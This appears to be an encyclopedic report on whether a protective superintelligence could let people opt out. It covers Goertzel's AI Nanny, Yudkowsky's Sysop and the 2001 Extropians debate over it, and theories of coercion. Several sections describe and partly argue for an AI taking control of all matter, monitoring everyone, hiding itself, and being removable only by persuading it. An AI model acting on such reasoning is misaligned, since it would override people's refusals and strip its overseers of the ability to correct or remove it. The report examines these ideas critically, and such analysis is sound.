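# Can a protective superintelligence let people opt out?

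## What a protective superintelligence would do, and what people could refuse

A protective superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, that is meant to keep a whole population safe. Futurists have described versions of the idea since the 1980s, usually as an answer to technologies that might let a handful of people kill very many. Most versions would protect everybody, including people who would rather do without it. Whether the system could leave those people alone is partly a question of design (could anyone build it to comply with a refusal?) and partly one of principle (should it comply?).

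In this report, a *guardian* is a superintelligent AI with the task and the power to protect a whole population. Its *subjects* are the people who live where it can act, whether or not they accept it. An *opt-out* is a subject's refusal of some or all of what the guardian does. *Exit* is the complete opt-out, in which a person or group leaves the guardian's reach.

### The case for a guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel based the case for an AI guardian on five premises. First, halting technological progress isn't feasible. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with fewer resources and less intelligence. Third, people meanwhile lose the ability to monitor what others are developing and to step in before a disaster. Fourth, a guardian with limited powers would be much easier to build than an AI that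 humanity could trust to remake the world. Fifth, a permanent freeze on new technology would be bad. Goertzel treats the fifth premise as a value judgement and the other four as empirical claims that are likely but not certain.

Goertzel's claim that destruction is getting easier matters most for opt-outs. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred gifted, alienated young scientists in league with terrorists. If such a group could bring down a civilisation, a guardian that exempts a few hundred people may fail to protect it. He infers the trend towards easier destruction from the general course of technology and gives no figures for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since developed the underlying idea in his "vulnerable world" argument.

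The engineer K. Eric Drexler had reached a similar conclusion a quarter of a century earlier, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), by ruling out the alternatives. He worried about nanotechnology, especially replicators, which are microscopic machines that copy themselves. He argued that if some researchers abstained, others would carry on, and if one country banned the work, another would take the lead. A worldwide treaty would have no obvious place to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry shades into nanotechnology by small, profitable steps, and no inspector could be sure that a hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough. Conquest would need a conqueror willing to watch the whole world for ever. Drexler granted that universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop independent development, but he thought that, in the hands of anything like a modern government, it would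 be about as dangerous as the technology itself. Goertzel's proposal keeps the universal policing but gives the job to an AI instead of a government.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed that a limited guardian would be easier to build. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully trustworthy AI. Goertzel partly agrees, conceding that nobody can specify the guardian's goals precisely. He would therefore instruct it to stay open to the possibility that it has misinterpreted them, but he admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too. An opt-out makes the task harder because somebody must also specify the goal "leave these people alone".

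### Four functions and four refusals

Suppose somebody has solved those problems and a guardian is at work. A settlement of 5,000 people sends it four requests: no medical help, no sensors, no bans on what the settlers build, and no authority over their children. Each request refuses a different kind of work, though the settlers may think of all four as a single demand to be left alone.

*Services* are what a guardian provides: medicine, advice, perhaps food and housing. People can opt out by declining them, as a patient declines an operation, and they usually bear the consequences themselves. Goertzel would give his guardian a mandate to help abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. "Involuntary" applies only to death, so the mandate would allow a ninety-year-old to choose to die, but it would not obviously allow someone to refuse treatment for tuberculosis.

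*Monitoring* is gathering information about what people do. Goertzel pictures surveillance systems that cover both the internet and the physical world. People who refuse monitoring are asking for a place the guardian cannot see into. Refusing doesn't change what the settlers are allowed to do there, but it leaves the guardian unable to know what they are doing. Everyone outside who relied on the guardian to know loses that assurance.

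*Prohibitions* are limits on what people may do or make. Human states enforce them mostly through threats and punishment, but a guardian could often use *prevention*, which makes the act impossible. For example, Drexler describes "limited assemblers", machines that build objects from molecules but make only what their programmers have allowed. If nobody has programmed one to make a nuclear weapon, none will make one, and the ban needs no police. To opt out of such a ban, a person would have to ask for an unrestricted machine.

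Drexler also describes a compromise, the sealed assembler laboratory, a device the size of a thumb with a work space no wider than a human hair. Anyone may build anything inside it, including dangerous replicators. Only information can leave, because any attempt to break in sets off a charge that destroys the contents. Designs that pass a public safety review can then go into production on limited assemblers. This might satisfy settlers who wanted only the freedom to invent, but it would not satisfy those who objected to outsiders deciding what leaves the laboratory.

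*Jurisdiction* is the authority to settle disputes and to decide on behalf of dependants, such as children and people too ill to choose for themselves. A settlement could obey all of the guardian's prohibitions and still insist that its own court have the final say. The request about children is a request for jurisdiction, and it is the only one of the four requests that the people most affected did not write.

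Exit means refusing all four functions. A community could accept or refuse each one separately, so there are sixteen possible arrangements, ranging from full acceptance to exit. Not all of them would be stable. A guardian that gave up its sensors but kept its prohibitions would have to enforce them some other way, at the border or inside the machines themselves. Drexler observed that checking an arms-control agreement on these technologies would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly. If the same is true of the settlement, a ban on dangerous construction may be incompatible with a right to be unobserved.

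### Coercion, paternalism and externality

*Coercion* means getting someone to act by making the alternatives worse than some *baseline*, the situation used to judge whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. If the guardian closes its hospitals to settlers who refuse its sensors, this is a threat when hospital care was already theirs. Otherwise, the guardian is only withholding a benefit. People disagree about which baseline is right.

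*Paternalism* means interfering with a person against their will for their own good. Forcing antibiotics on the settler with tuberculosis to make her healthier is paternalism.

An *externality* is a harm or risk that one person's choice imposes on others who did not choose it. If the settler leaves her infection untreated, the risk of catching it is an externality for anyone who shares a room with her. The guardian could therefore have two separate reasons to give her antibiotics, a paternalist one, which is to protect her, and another, which is to protect the people around her. When she says her health is her own business, she answers only the paternalist reason.

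Great power does not by itself amount to coercion. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to physics, which people obey in everything they do but which does not coerce their will. On this view, a superintelligence could make it one of its aims not to coerce, and weaker minds would still make their own decisions. The comparison fits a guardian that sets some general conditions and then stands back better than one that answers a letter from 5,000 particular people, because the second guardian, unlike the laws of physics, could have acted differently. The same essay assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether AI systems seize control or humans build a superintelligence that shares their interests. If that assumption is right, nobody can exit in the strict sense, and the settlers can have only the opt-outs that the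 governing system allows.

### The guardians that people have proposed

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is an early warning about protective machines. Its robots, meant to guard people from harm, end up forbidding nearly everything a person might want to do.

Drexler's proposal is among the least intrusive. His "active shields" are automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. His example is a system in space that detects a mass launch of missiles, classifies it as a first strike and shoots the missiles down. It would run without daily orders from any general, and its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, so that it would hinder every attacker. This shield provides no services and settles no disputes, so a person who launches no missiles has hardly anything to opt out of. A shield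 against microscopic replicators would presumably require much closer monitoring.

Drexler wanted shields that would help to secure "a future with room for diversity", but his reasoning counts against leaving their protection. He calls hiding behind a wall and running far away "brittle" methods, because replicators might breach the wall or cross the distance, so people who left would still be exposed to them. He also expects the shields to win partly because attackers would have only what they could gather in secret within the protected territory. An attacker in a settlement that nobody inspects could gather resources openly.

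Goertzel's AI Nanny would come close to performing all four functions. He imagines a system perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and connections to factories, buildings and cars. It would also have a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its other goals. He presented it as more feasible than Eliezer Yudkowsky's projects. One of Yudkowsky's ideas was the Sysop, a superintelligence that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes as an "operating system" for a solar system's matter. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

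The Nanny has no individual opt-out. The nearest provision is a strong inhibition against taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. That would do little to protect 5,000 settlers, because they make up less than one millionth of humanity. Installing the Nanny wouldn't require their agreement, since Goertzel thinks that either the most powerful governments would cooperate to install it or a single party would do it without asking anyone else.

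Goertzel instead offers dissenters an end date. The Nanny would give up control within 200 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. It would hand over to a more intelligent AI, however, so the settlers' descendants could find themselves with a new guardian. Goertzel hopes that people who prefer to stay as they are will then be able to, but he presents this as a personal wish, not as part of the design. He also allows for restarting the Nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved. In a later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he considers a version that would permanently hold off the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

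Goertzel calls his own idea odious, and says the same of government, which he thinks people need anyway. But a person who cannot stand one government can sometimes move to another country, and nobody could leave the Nanny that way because there would be only one. His comparison leaves out this difference, which matters a great deal to the settlers.

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) includes three guardians in its survey of possible futures. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The settlers would be among those who disagree. The "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. It doesn't need to supply doctors or judges, so it could grant the settlement nearly everything. But it could never lift its ban on building another superintelligence,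 because enforcing that ban is its purpose, and it would still need a way to check that the settlers were complying. The "protector god" makes people happier while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Settlers could not refuse a guardian they had never detected, and even if they believed they had left its protection, they might be wrong.

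Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" scenario has no guardian, but it contains a more recognisable opt-out. Many superintelligent AIs compete there, and the only rule they share is the protection of private property. Early on, groups of humans banded together and forbade selling property in their zones to non-humans. The zones also ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence or above. A small fraction of humanity has chosen to live in them. Their lives are much like today's but richer, with cures for most present diseases, and they have only a limited understanding of what happens outside. The arrangement depends on the property rule, which the residents cannot enforce against the AIs. Tegmark doubts that it would last, and asks why machines that need nothing from humans should keep respecting human property.

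## The 2001 debate about leaving the Sysop

In 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether anyone could leave the Sysop, a single superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky said might have to control all the matter in the solar system. Extropians wanted technology to extend human life and ability, and many of them had libertarian politics. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More, who helped found the movement's magazine, thought governments were holding research back. Several people on the list wanted to know how they could get away from the Sysop.

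### How the Sysop would work

To write to the disk on an ordinary computer, a program must send a request through an application programming interface (API), and the operating system either carries out the request or returns an error. Yudkowsky applied this arrangement to physical matter. Gordon Worley's *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) quotes and attacks a message in which Yudkowsky said that people would own and control their own "computronium" (matter arranged for computing), but would control it through the Sysop's API. If they tried to violate another citizen's rights, they would get an error.

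In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop's interface might become transparent for a person who hated interference. Such a person could do whatever they liked with their own matter, but if they tried to make it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, the Sysop would block the attempt with an "illegal operation" message rather than punish them. The book's glossary gives three examples of requests the Sysop would refuse: to kill someone, to use more than one's share of the solar system's resources, and to upload someone (move their mind into a computer) against their will. Otherwise the Sysop would do what people asked, even if they asked it to make them superintelligent.

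Yudkowsky also described how such a system might arrive. The first friendly superintelligence, which he called the Transition Guide, would judge whether the world needed a Sysop. If so, it would develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, build a Sysop or turn itself into one, and sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. People could not refuse the sweep, but afterward they could choose to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, stay on the old Earth, or stay there for a while to think about it.

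People who stayed behind would keep the Earth, which Yudkowsky thought fair because it is a tiny fraction of the solar system's mass. But he expected the Sysop to remain there too, he hoped unobtrusively, to stop anyone from absorbing the other residents or building an AI on a home computer to torment it. The settlement of 5,000 people could therefore refuse all of the Sysop's services, but not its monitoring, its ban on violating rights, or its authority to say what counts as a violation.

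### Why the Sysop had to reach everywhere

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for this reach, both in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most humans in the novel live as software in "polises", independent communities that each run on their own hardware and live in peace. Yudkowsky doubted that the peace would last.

Yudkowsky compared a series of independent superintelligences to a deck of cards. Most cards are harmless, but someone who keeps turning them over will eventually reach the ace of spades, an AI that attacks everyone else. If each AI has the same independent probability *p* of being an aggressor, the probability of at least one aggressor among *n* AIs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Yudkowsky gave no value for *p*, but if it were 1%, this probability would be about 63% for a hundred AIs and about 99% for five hundred. The argument also assumes that the aggressor could defeat its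 neighbours, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knows whether attack or defence wins at the limit of technology.

Yudkowsky's other reason applies if defence is stronger than attack. The ruler of an impregnable polis could create trillions of conscious minds and torture them, and no outsider could get in to help. He called this the "hell polis" problem. Under a Sysop, people might still live in communities with very different rules, but the Sysop would step in if anybody tried to create a victim.

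### March 2001: property, starships and lifeboats

Worley objected on 15 March that the Sysop would restrict what he could do with his own computronium, made with his own nanobots. He blamed most of history's problems on people trying to control resources that belong to others. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, but he thought either would be better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

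Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. He did not accept "having nanobots fully under my control" because he counted it as an intangible quality. This rule excludes Worley's complaint without answering it, because Worley was objecting to who holds final control. A person can object to that without wanting to fire lasers at houses.

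Robert Bradbury (2001) took up the challenge by proposing to manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and have a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky replied that this was probably child abuse, but that he was not sure. He thought there might be nothing wrong with it if some woman had freely concluded that she would not mind someone copying her, altering the copy and erasing it. Another member, Emlyn, pointed out that nobody on the list knew what a Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was how far one expected the Sysop to decide such cases correctly. The challenge therefore depends on trusting the Sysop's moral judgement in cases where Yudkowsky, who invented the idea, did not know the answer.

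Justin Corwin asked about an experiment in which he would simulate some minds of roughly human intelligence to study a point in game theory. Most would get hurt, and at the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, which would kill them. Yudkowsky (2001) told him that he could not run the simulation in enough detail to produce actual citizens and would have to study the problem more abstractly. Corwin then asked why he couldn't just run away from the Sysop's territory if he disliked this answer.

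Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would need a starship, and that the matter for it would have to come from the solar system, where the Sysop would control all matter. The ship would therefore be "SysopMatter", and Corwin probably would be too. At Alpha Centauri, he would build things with tools made of SysopMatter, which would produce more SysopMatter. He might never notice this unless he tried to torture somebody. The Sysop would therefore travel with anyone who left, however far they went.

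Yudkowsky did allow one exception. He thought unmodified biology could probably be left free of the Sysop. This would matter a good deal to the settlers because it would keep the machinery out of their bodies and brains, but it would not cover their computers or a ship. A biological human could be free of the Sysop only as long as he had no powerful tools that were also free of it.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had given another reason why running would not help. A list member called sayke had talked of heading for Alpha Centauri instead of fighting over the solar system. Yudkowsky (2000) answered that nobody can outrun a "Power", his word for a superintelligence, and that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough. If a thousand people all tried to become Powers and fought it out, he gave each a 0.1% chance of winning. He thought a trusted Sysop might have a 30% chance of working. The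 0.1% is one winner divided by a thousand equal contenders, but he did not derive the 30%. He was asking people to give up any independent refuge for a plan he expected to fail more often than not, because he thought the alternatives were hopeless.

In the same message, Yudkowsky accepted that the alternatives might turn out better. Sayke had suggested that the Powers might all go elsewhere or reach a stalemate. Yudkowsky said that the Sysop could then set people free with a clear conscience. So he would accept people leaving, but only once the Sysop had found it to be safe.

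Jim Fehlinger (2001) worried about the very long term. A Sysop would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, to out-think any group of its clients who might conspire against it, since they would be improving too. It might change in some unforeseen way and need correcting. He asked whether a person could take direct control of his own computronium by splitting off a separate universe and leaving the Sysop behind for good, and whether that person could take a friend. He also asked whether all the clients could unanimously decide to abandon the Sysop together.

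Yudkowsky answered the worry but not the three questions. He said that nobody would program the Sysop to stay in charge. It would be a friendly superintelligence that had concluded that a Sysop was the best arrangement, and under enough pressure it would change its mind. People could then leave in a "lifeboat", free of the Sysop. But the lifeboat was only for a catastrophe that had already broken the arrangement and left extinction as the alternative, and Yudkowsky thought such a catastrophe totally implausible. Fehlinger had asked whether he could leave in ordinary circumstances, which this did not answer.

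Yudkowsky's two reasons for a Sysop suggest how he might have answered. If the new universe is permanently cut off, the deck-of-cards argument no longer applies, because nothing that happens there can reach the people left behind. The hell polis argument still applies, since a man alone in his own universe could fill it with minds and torture them. Taking a consenting friend would not change this. Even if everyone who existed agreed to the departure, the possible victims do not exist yet and could not have agreed. The case against a complete and seemingly harmless exit therefore rests almost entirely on protecting people whom the leavers might create. It would be much harder to justify refusing someone who had no means of creating anyone.

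### August 2001: Atkins and Sandberg

The argument resumed on 3 August in a thread about stem cells. A member called "Reason" had claimed that a libertarian society cannot exist, because somebody has to coerce the people who would set up a different system. Brian Atkins (2001), of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, had offered the Sysop as a solution. Nobody would have to change their mind or live as a libertarian. People could form governments inside it or keep to themselves, and nobody could harm anyone without their consent.

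Reason asked what would happen to a group that used its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and take away everyone else's. Atkins said that the Sysop would stop them, and that any coercion would result only from their own attempt to coerce others. This is a fair answer about Reason's group, but it doesn't fit Corwin, who wanted a ship that the Sysop did not control and could want that without meaning to coerce anybody. Everyone has to live with the Sysop's interface, including people who never attempt anything forbidden and so never see an error message. Whether preventing an act counts as coercion also depends on the baseline it is compared against.

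Atkins added that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most friendly thing to do. This would work well if the Sysop had sound judgement and had only overestimated how much it was needed. It would help much less in Fehlinger's case, where the Sysop's judgement has gone wrong, because critics would have to convince the Sysop of that and would have no other way to remove it.

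He argued for the Sysop on the grounds that the alternatives are unstable. If minds keep improving, he said, nobody is fully safe unless they are as intelligent as the most intelligent individual, who could otherwise invent a weapon they couldn't stop. Even among equals, several could gang up on one. He asked what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death.

Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Sysops and enlightened despots*, replied that stable states are dead states. Instead, he proposed a "self-organised critical state", a society that keeps changing, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He also doubted the assumptions behind the Sysop that some technologies are instantly devastating and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible.

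His main objection was that enlightened despots fail because they would need accurate knowledge of what everybody wants. An AI in the same position would have to process about as much information as all of society, and grow whenever society became more complex. Society would then either stop growing or end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

Atkins thought the task was smaller. He argued that the Sysop would have to match only the most complex single entity in its territory, and that it could place copies of itself wherever they were needed. Once it had examined something new, it would have the "recipe" on file. He expected the overhead to stay fairly steady, like that of electricity or government.

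The copies would spread the work of watching people without reducing it. If a society has *N* minds and following each takes one unit of computing, a single watcher needs *N* units, and *N* copies with one unit each also need *N* units in total. The stored recipes would reduce the work if most of what people do resembles something the Sysop has seen before, but minds that keep redesigning themselves may not behave in familiar ways. Matching the cleverest individual is also not enough if people can conspire, as Fehlinger had pointed out. The 5,000 settlers alone form about 12.5 million pairs. In an undated forum comment, Philip Goetz guessed that a sysop would take up 20% to 50% of all accessible computing matter, and more if it suppressed its rivals. He based these figures on an assumption about how intelligence would be distributed, so they illustrate how large the problem Sandberg worried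 about could be, but are not evidence for it.

How much the objection matters depends on what the Sysop has to understand. To block a laser, it must recognise the laser, but it doesn't need to know why the owner is angry. But its rules also depend on consent and on who counts as a person. Corwin's simulation might be a harmless game or a massacre, and the Sysop could tell only by examining what was happening inside his computer. That requires the detailed knowledge of private activity that Sandberg thought would take so many resources to gather, and that many people who opt out would most want to withhold. Sandberg (2002) returned to the subject in February, after another member quoted a story about an AI that manages everyone's meetings to avoid conflict. In a passage quoted by a poster called Technotranscendence (2002), he wrote that even with full information, such an AI would face an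 immense optimisation problem in real time, and that by preventing every bad encounter it might cause something far worse later.

Sandberg further argued that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can settle whether they are dangerous. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself and see what it did. Sandberg's argument is stronger here. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of whether a program will ever do harm. A simulation that has been harmless for a million steps may turn harmful on the next. The Sysop could permit only what it had proved safe, but that would confine people to a small part of what is possible, as Sandberg had predicted. It could also let programs run and block the first forbidden act, which is how the API seems to work.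 This should be good enough for a laser, but it would be too late for a physics experiment whose first result was the disaster.

Sandberg's remaining objection, the one most relevant to leaving, was that the Sysop might run into some danger while searching for dangers, and people might die because nobody had let them disperse. Atkins answered that it would warn everyone it could. In December he added on SL4, another mailing list, that people in a no-win situation would hear about it and decide for themselves. Jeff Bone (2001), in *Sysop yet again*, objected that a useful warning has to come early, which requires very fine-grained prediction, and physics limits how accurate prediction can be. A warning is also of little use if people have nowhere to go. Colonists in ships of SysopMatter could escape an exploding star, but they would take any fault in the Sysop with them. Dispersal protects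 people against such a fault only if some of them are out of the Sysop's reach.

Sandberg's case for dispersal and Yudkowsky's deck of cards rest on the same probabilities. If a hundred independent colonies each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, it is practically certain that they won't all go wrong, which favours Sandberg, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will, which favours Yudkowsky. Letting people leave is wise if a failed colony ruins only itself, because the others survive, but if it can destroy the others, every departure adds to the danger for everyone. The disagreement therefore depends on whether attack or defence wins between advanced civilisations, which Yudkowsky had already said could go either way.

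Even if the failures stay local, Sandberg's alternative may not preserve what people care about. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explored scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms but gradually eliminates the ones that humans value. Countermeasures might keep emerging in such a world without protecting anyone like us. In an earlier post about a novel with many enlightened despots, Sandberg had written that having more of them reduces the risks but never eliminates them, and Sandberg did not claim that spreading power makes people safe. Atkins thought the burden of proof lay as much on Sandberg as on himself, and neither of them could meet it.

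### December 2001: Yudkowsky drops the scenario

In August, Atkins told Sandberg that the Singularity Institute had removed nearly every reference to the Sysop from its website months before, and now talked about a "Transition Guide" instead. On 6 December, Yudkowsky gave up the Sysop scenario as well, in a thread called *The Politics of Dancing*.

Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer, had said on SL4 that he found the idea rather offensive, whatever it was called. In a reply that he forwarded to the Extropians the same day, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that people instinctively fear minds because every mind their ancestors met was human and might interfere with them. He said that if a superintelligence had no wish to boss anyone about, its motives could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. He also mentioned Worley's variant, the "Unix Scenario", in which the underlying system is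 not a conscious process. Yudkowsky found this variant less plausible but thought it less likely to remind people of gods and fathers.

The comparison with physics addresses the fear of meddling better than the fear of error. Unlike gravity, a Sysop would have to judge whether Bradbury's manufactured girlfriend has really consented, and it could get the answer wrong even with the best motives.

Yudkowsky also insisted that the scenario was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The first friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed a Sysop. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had listed some findings that would count against one, including that people who hate Sysops would suffer more frustration under one than the victims of hell polises would suffer without it. On this view, refusal is one consideration for the AI to weigh. If others outweigh it, the AI creates the Sysop, and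 the people who refused still live under it.

In his other message that morning, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He said this was because he could not explain it to a substantial minority of people, who kept seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief handing out favours. He did not say that Worley, Fehlinger or Sandberg had refuted it. He also told Bradbury, who wanted to direct his own evolution, that under a Sysop people could still "go it alone" and rewire their own neurons without its help, although he advised against it. That would have let Bradbury decline the Sysop's services, but Corwin had wanted to escape its control, and the answer to him was the same as in March.

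## What counts as coercion when the guardian sets the alternatives

Brian Atkins told the Extropians that the Sysop would coerce only people who were trying to coerce somebody else. That is true on some theories of coercion and false on others. Philosophers have proposed many such theories since 1969, mostly by arguing about robbers, slave-owners and employers. A protector that runs the hospitals, supplies the tools and decides who may use the land is a harder case, because it controls so many of the alternatives people can compare its proposals with.

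### Threats, offers and rights

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) began the modern discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses his analysis into six conditions, which a guardian could easily meet. Suppose it wants the 5,000 settlers, who live without sensors, to install them, and tells them it will close their hospital if they don't. If they believe it and install the sensors partly to keep the hospital open, the guardian has coerced them.

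If the settlers refuse and lose the hospital, nobody has coerced them in Nozick's sense, because the threat didn't work. Most philosophers who have written on this point seem to agree with him, though some would say the guardian acted coercively without succeeding. So the settlers who lose the most by refusing cannot say the guardian coerced them, and would have to complain about something else, such as the loss of the hospital.

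It is harder to say what makes the guardian's proposal a threat. Offers and threats both promise one thing if the recipient agrees and another if she doesn't. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The robber differs from the company in making his victim worse off than some baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

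In Nozick's best-known example, a man beats his slave regularly, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses gets only the beating he was going to get anyway, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the slave would prefer, which is the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

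This rule does not always favour the moral baseline. David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 starts demanding an unpleasant favour as well. The dealer ought not to supply drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement to going without, so the new demand is also a threat. Likewise, even if the guardian never owed the settlers a hospital, they are used to having one, so a proposal to take it away may be a threat.

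Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses only the moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would be violating her rights. The threat is coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though people would be much slower to accept it as an excuse for murder.

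Atkins was in effect relying on a theory like Wertheimer's. If the Sysop stops people only from doing what they have no right to do, it never leaves them worse off than they ought to be, and so never coerces them. Zimmerman thought such theories made coercion uninteresting. Socialists and defenders of capitalism argue about whether employers coerce workers because both think coercion would count against the system. If they first had to settle who has a right to what, they would already have decided the main question, and nobody would care whether the workers were coerced. Similarly, anyone who knows that the settlers have a right to their hospital doesn't need a theory of coercion to see that closing it would wrong them.

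### Where the bad alternatives came from

Zimmerman tried to explain the slave case without mentioning rights. He accepted that the owner is making an offer, since the slave is better off with it than without it. But he called the offer coercive because the slave would much rather start from a situation in which he is not a slave, and the owner is actively keeping him out of that situation. The preferred situation has to be feasible, and freeing the slave is feasible even if it would cost the owner a fortune.

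Zimmerman's clearest example has two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and comes back the next day to offer him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. The other had no part in the kidnapping but makes the man the same offer. Zimmerman held that both exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him. In the same way, a monopolist who quietly buys up the world's penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, while a seller who can charge that price because an accident destroyed everyone else's stock only exploits them.

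Zimmerman also thought that intentions matter, at least in some cases. He compared two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer him a plea bargain. One brings the charge because he believes he can prove it. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to scare the man into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition was that only the prosecutor with the weak case makes a coercive offer.

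Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that an autonomous life requires, among other things, an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a woman on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She makes decisions all day, perhaps very good ones, but all of them are about staying alive. Nobody is coercing her, yet she is not leading an autonomous life. Raz had a separate account of coercion, but his test for autonomy is useful here because we can apply it without setting a baseline or finding someone at fault.

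In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Scott Anderson objected that most philosophers since Nozick had focused on the pressure victims feel and neglected the power coercers hold. In his view, coercion is the use of a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do, either through threats or by stopping the person directly. Anderson starts from killing, shackling and imprisonment and extends the idea to exile and to denying people food, shelter or tools. He also includes monopolies over a few crucial goods, such as medical care.

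A guardian would have this kind of power over everyone, but Anderson doesn't consider merely having it to be coercion. He says that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals in nearly all respects if the man gives her meaningful assurances that he won't use his strength against her. Theorists of domination would still object to his strength. On Anderson's account, the guardian coerces people if it uses its power, or indicates that it might, to get its way.

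### How a guardian can move the baseline

It is easy to say how a robbery makes the victim worse off, because the robber did not arrange her earlier life. It can be harder to say how a guardian makes its subjects worse off, because it may have arranged most of their lives.

Suppose the guardian wants to put sensors in the settlement without threatening anyone. One January it announces that hospitals will now run on one-year licences, which will lapse unless it renews them. The following January, it offers to renew the settlers' licence if they accept sensors. By then everyone expects the hospital to close, so relative to that expectation the guardian is offering to save it. The settlers would lose the hospital if they refused, just as they would under an outright threat, but the guardian has turned the threat into an offer by giving a year's notice. Nozick could still call it a threat if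 the settlers had a right to the hospital. If they had no such right, his theory would have trouble explaining what was wrong with the scheme.

The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that Harry Frankfurt rejected the expected course of events as a baseline because a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", is what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. Without the robber, for example, his victim walks home with her money. But if Ben Goertzel is right about how much damage small groups will be able to do, everybody might die without the guardian. Almost anything it proposed would then be an offer, including life imprisonment. This seems far too generous to protectors, because saving someone's life doesn't give the rescuer a right to treat the rest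 of it as a favour.

Zimmerman's account is less vulnerable to this trick because it makes coercion depend on what the guardian is keeping from people. But after fifty years of free hospitals, the settlers may have no doctors of their own because nobody needed to train any. It would be hard to say whether the guardian prevented them from having a medical school or they just never built one.

Wertheimer's baseline is the most secure of these because the settlers' rights don't change when a guardian makes an announcement. But somebody has to decide what those rights are, and a guardian with jurisdiction over disputes would be deciding its own case.

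Judging a guardian one proposal at a time may be a mistake. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* argues that a society's basic institutions are inherently coercive, and that this is part of why political decisions about them call for public justification. It also finds Anderson's approach more suitable for this purpose than the accounts that focus on pressure. On this view, the settlers could ask the guardian to justify the licensing scheme as soon as it announced the scheme, without waiting for the demand about sensors.

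### Three proposals to the settlement

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. In the first column of the table, the settlers already use the guardian's hospital, and the guardian will stop treating them there if they refuse sensors. In the second, they keep the hospital whatever they decide, and the guardian offers a new medicine to people who accept sensors. In the last, nobody has been able to leave the guardian's territory before. The guardian now lets anyone leave and live without it, but the only land available is barren.

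| Account | Accept sensors or lose medical care | Accept sensors and receive new medicine | Leave, but the land outside is barren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A threat, and coercion if the settlers give in because of it | An offer, unless the guardian owes them the medicine anyway | An offer, unless it owes them a better way out |
| Wertheimer | Coercion only if they have a right to the care and no reasonable alternative | Coercion only if they have a right to the medicine and cannot reasonably do without it | Coercion only if they have a right to better terms and no reasonable choice but to stay |
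| Zimmerman | Coercion if the loss is serious and they cannot get care elsewhere | A coercive offer if the guardian keeps them from getting the medicine any other way | A coercive offer if the guardian keeps them from better land |
| Raz (range of options) | Adequate for those who accept; perhaps not for a refuser who needs treatment to live | Adequate either way, if it was adequate before | Adequate for those who stay; inadequate for those who leave, if survival takes all their effort |
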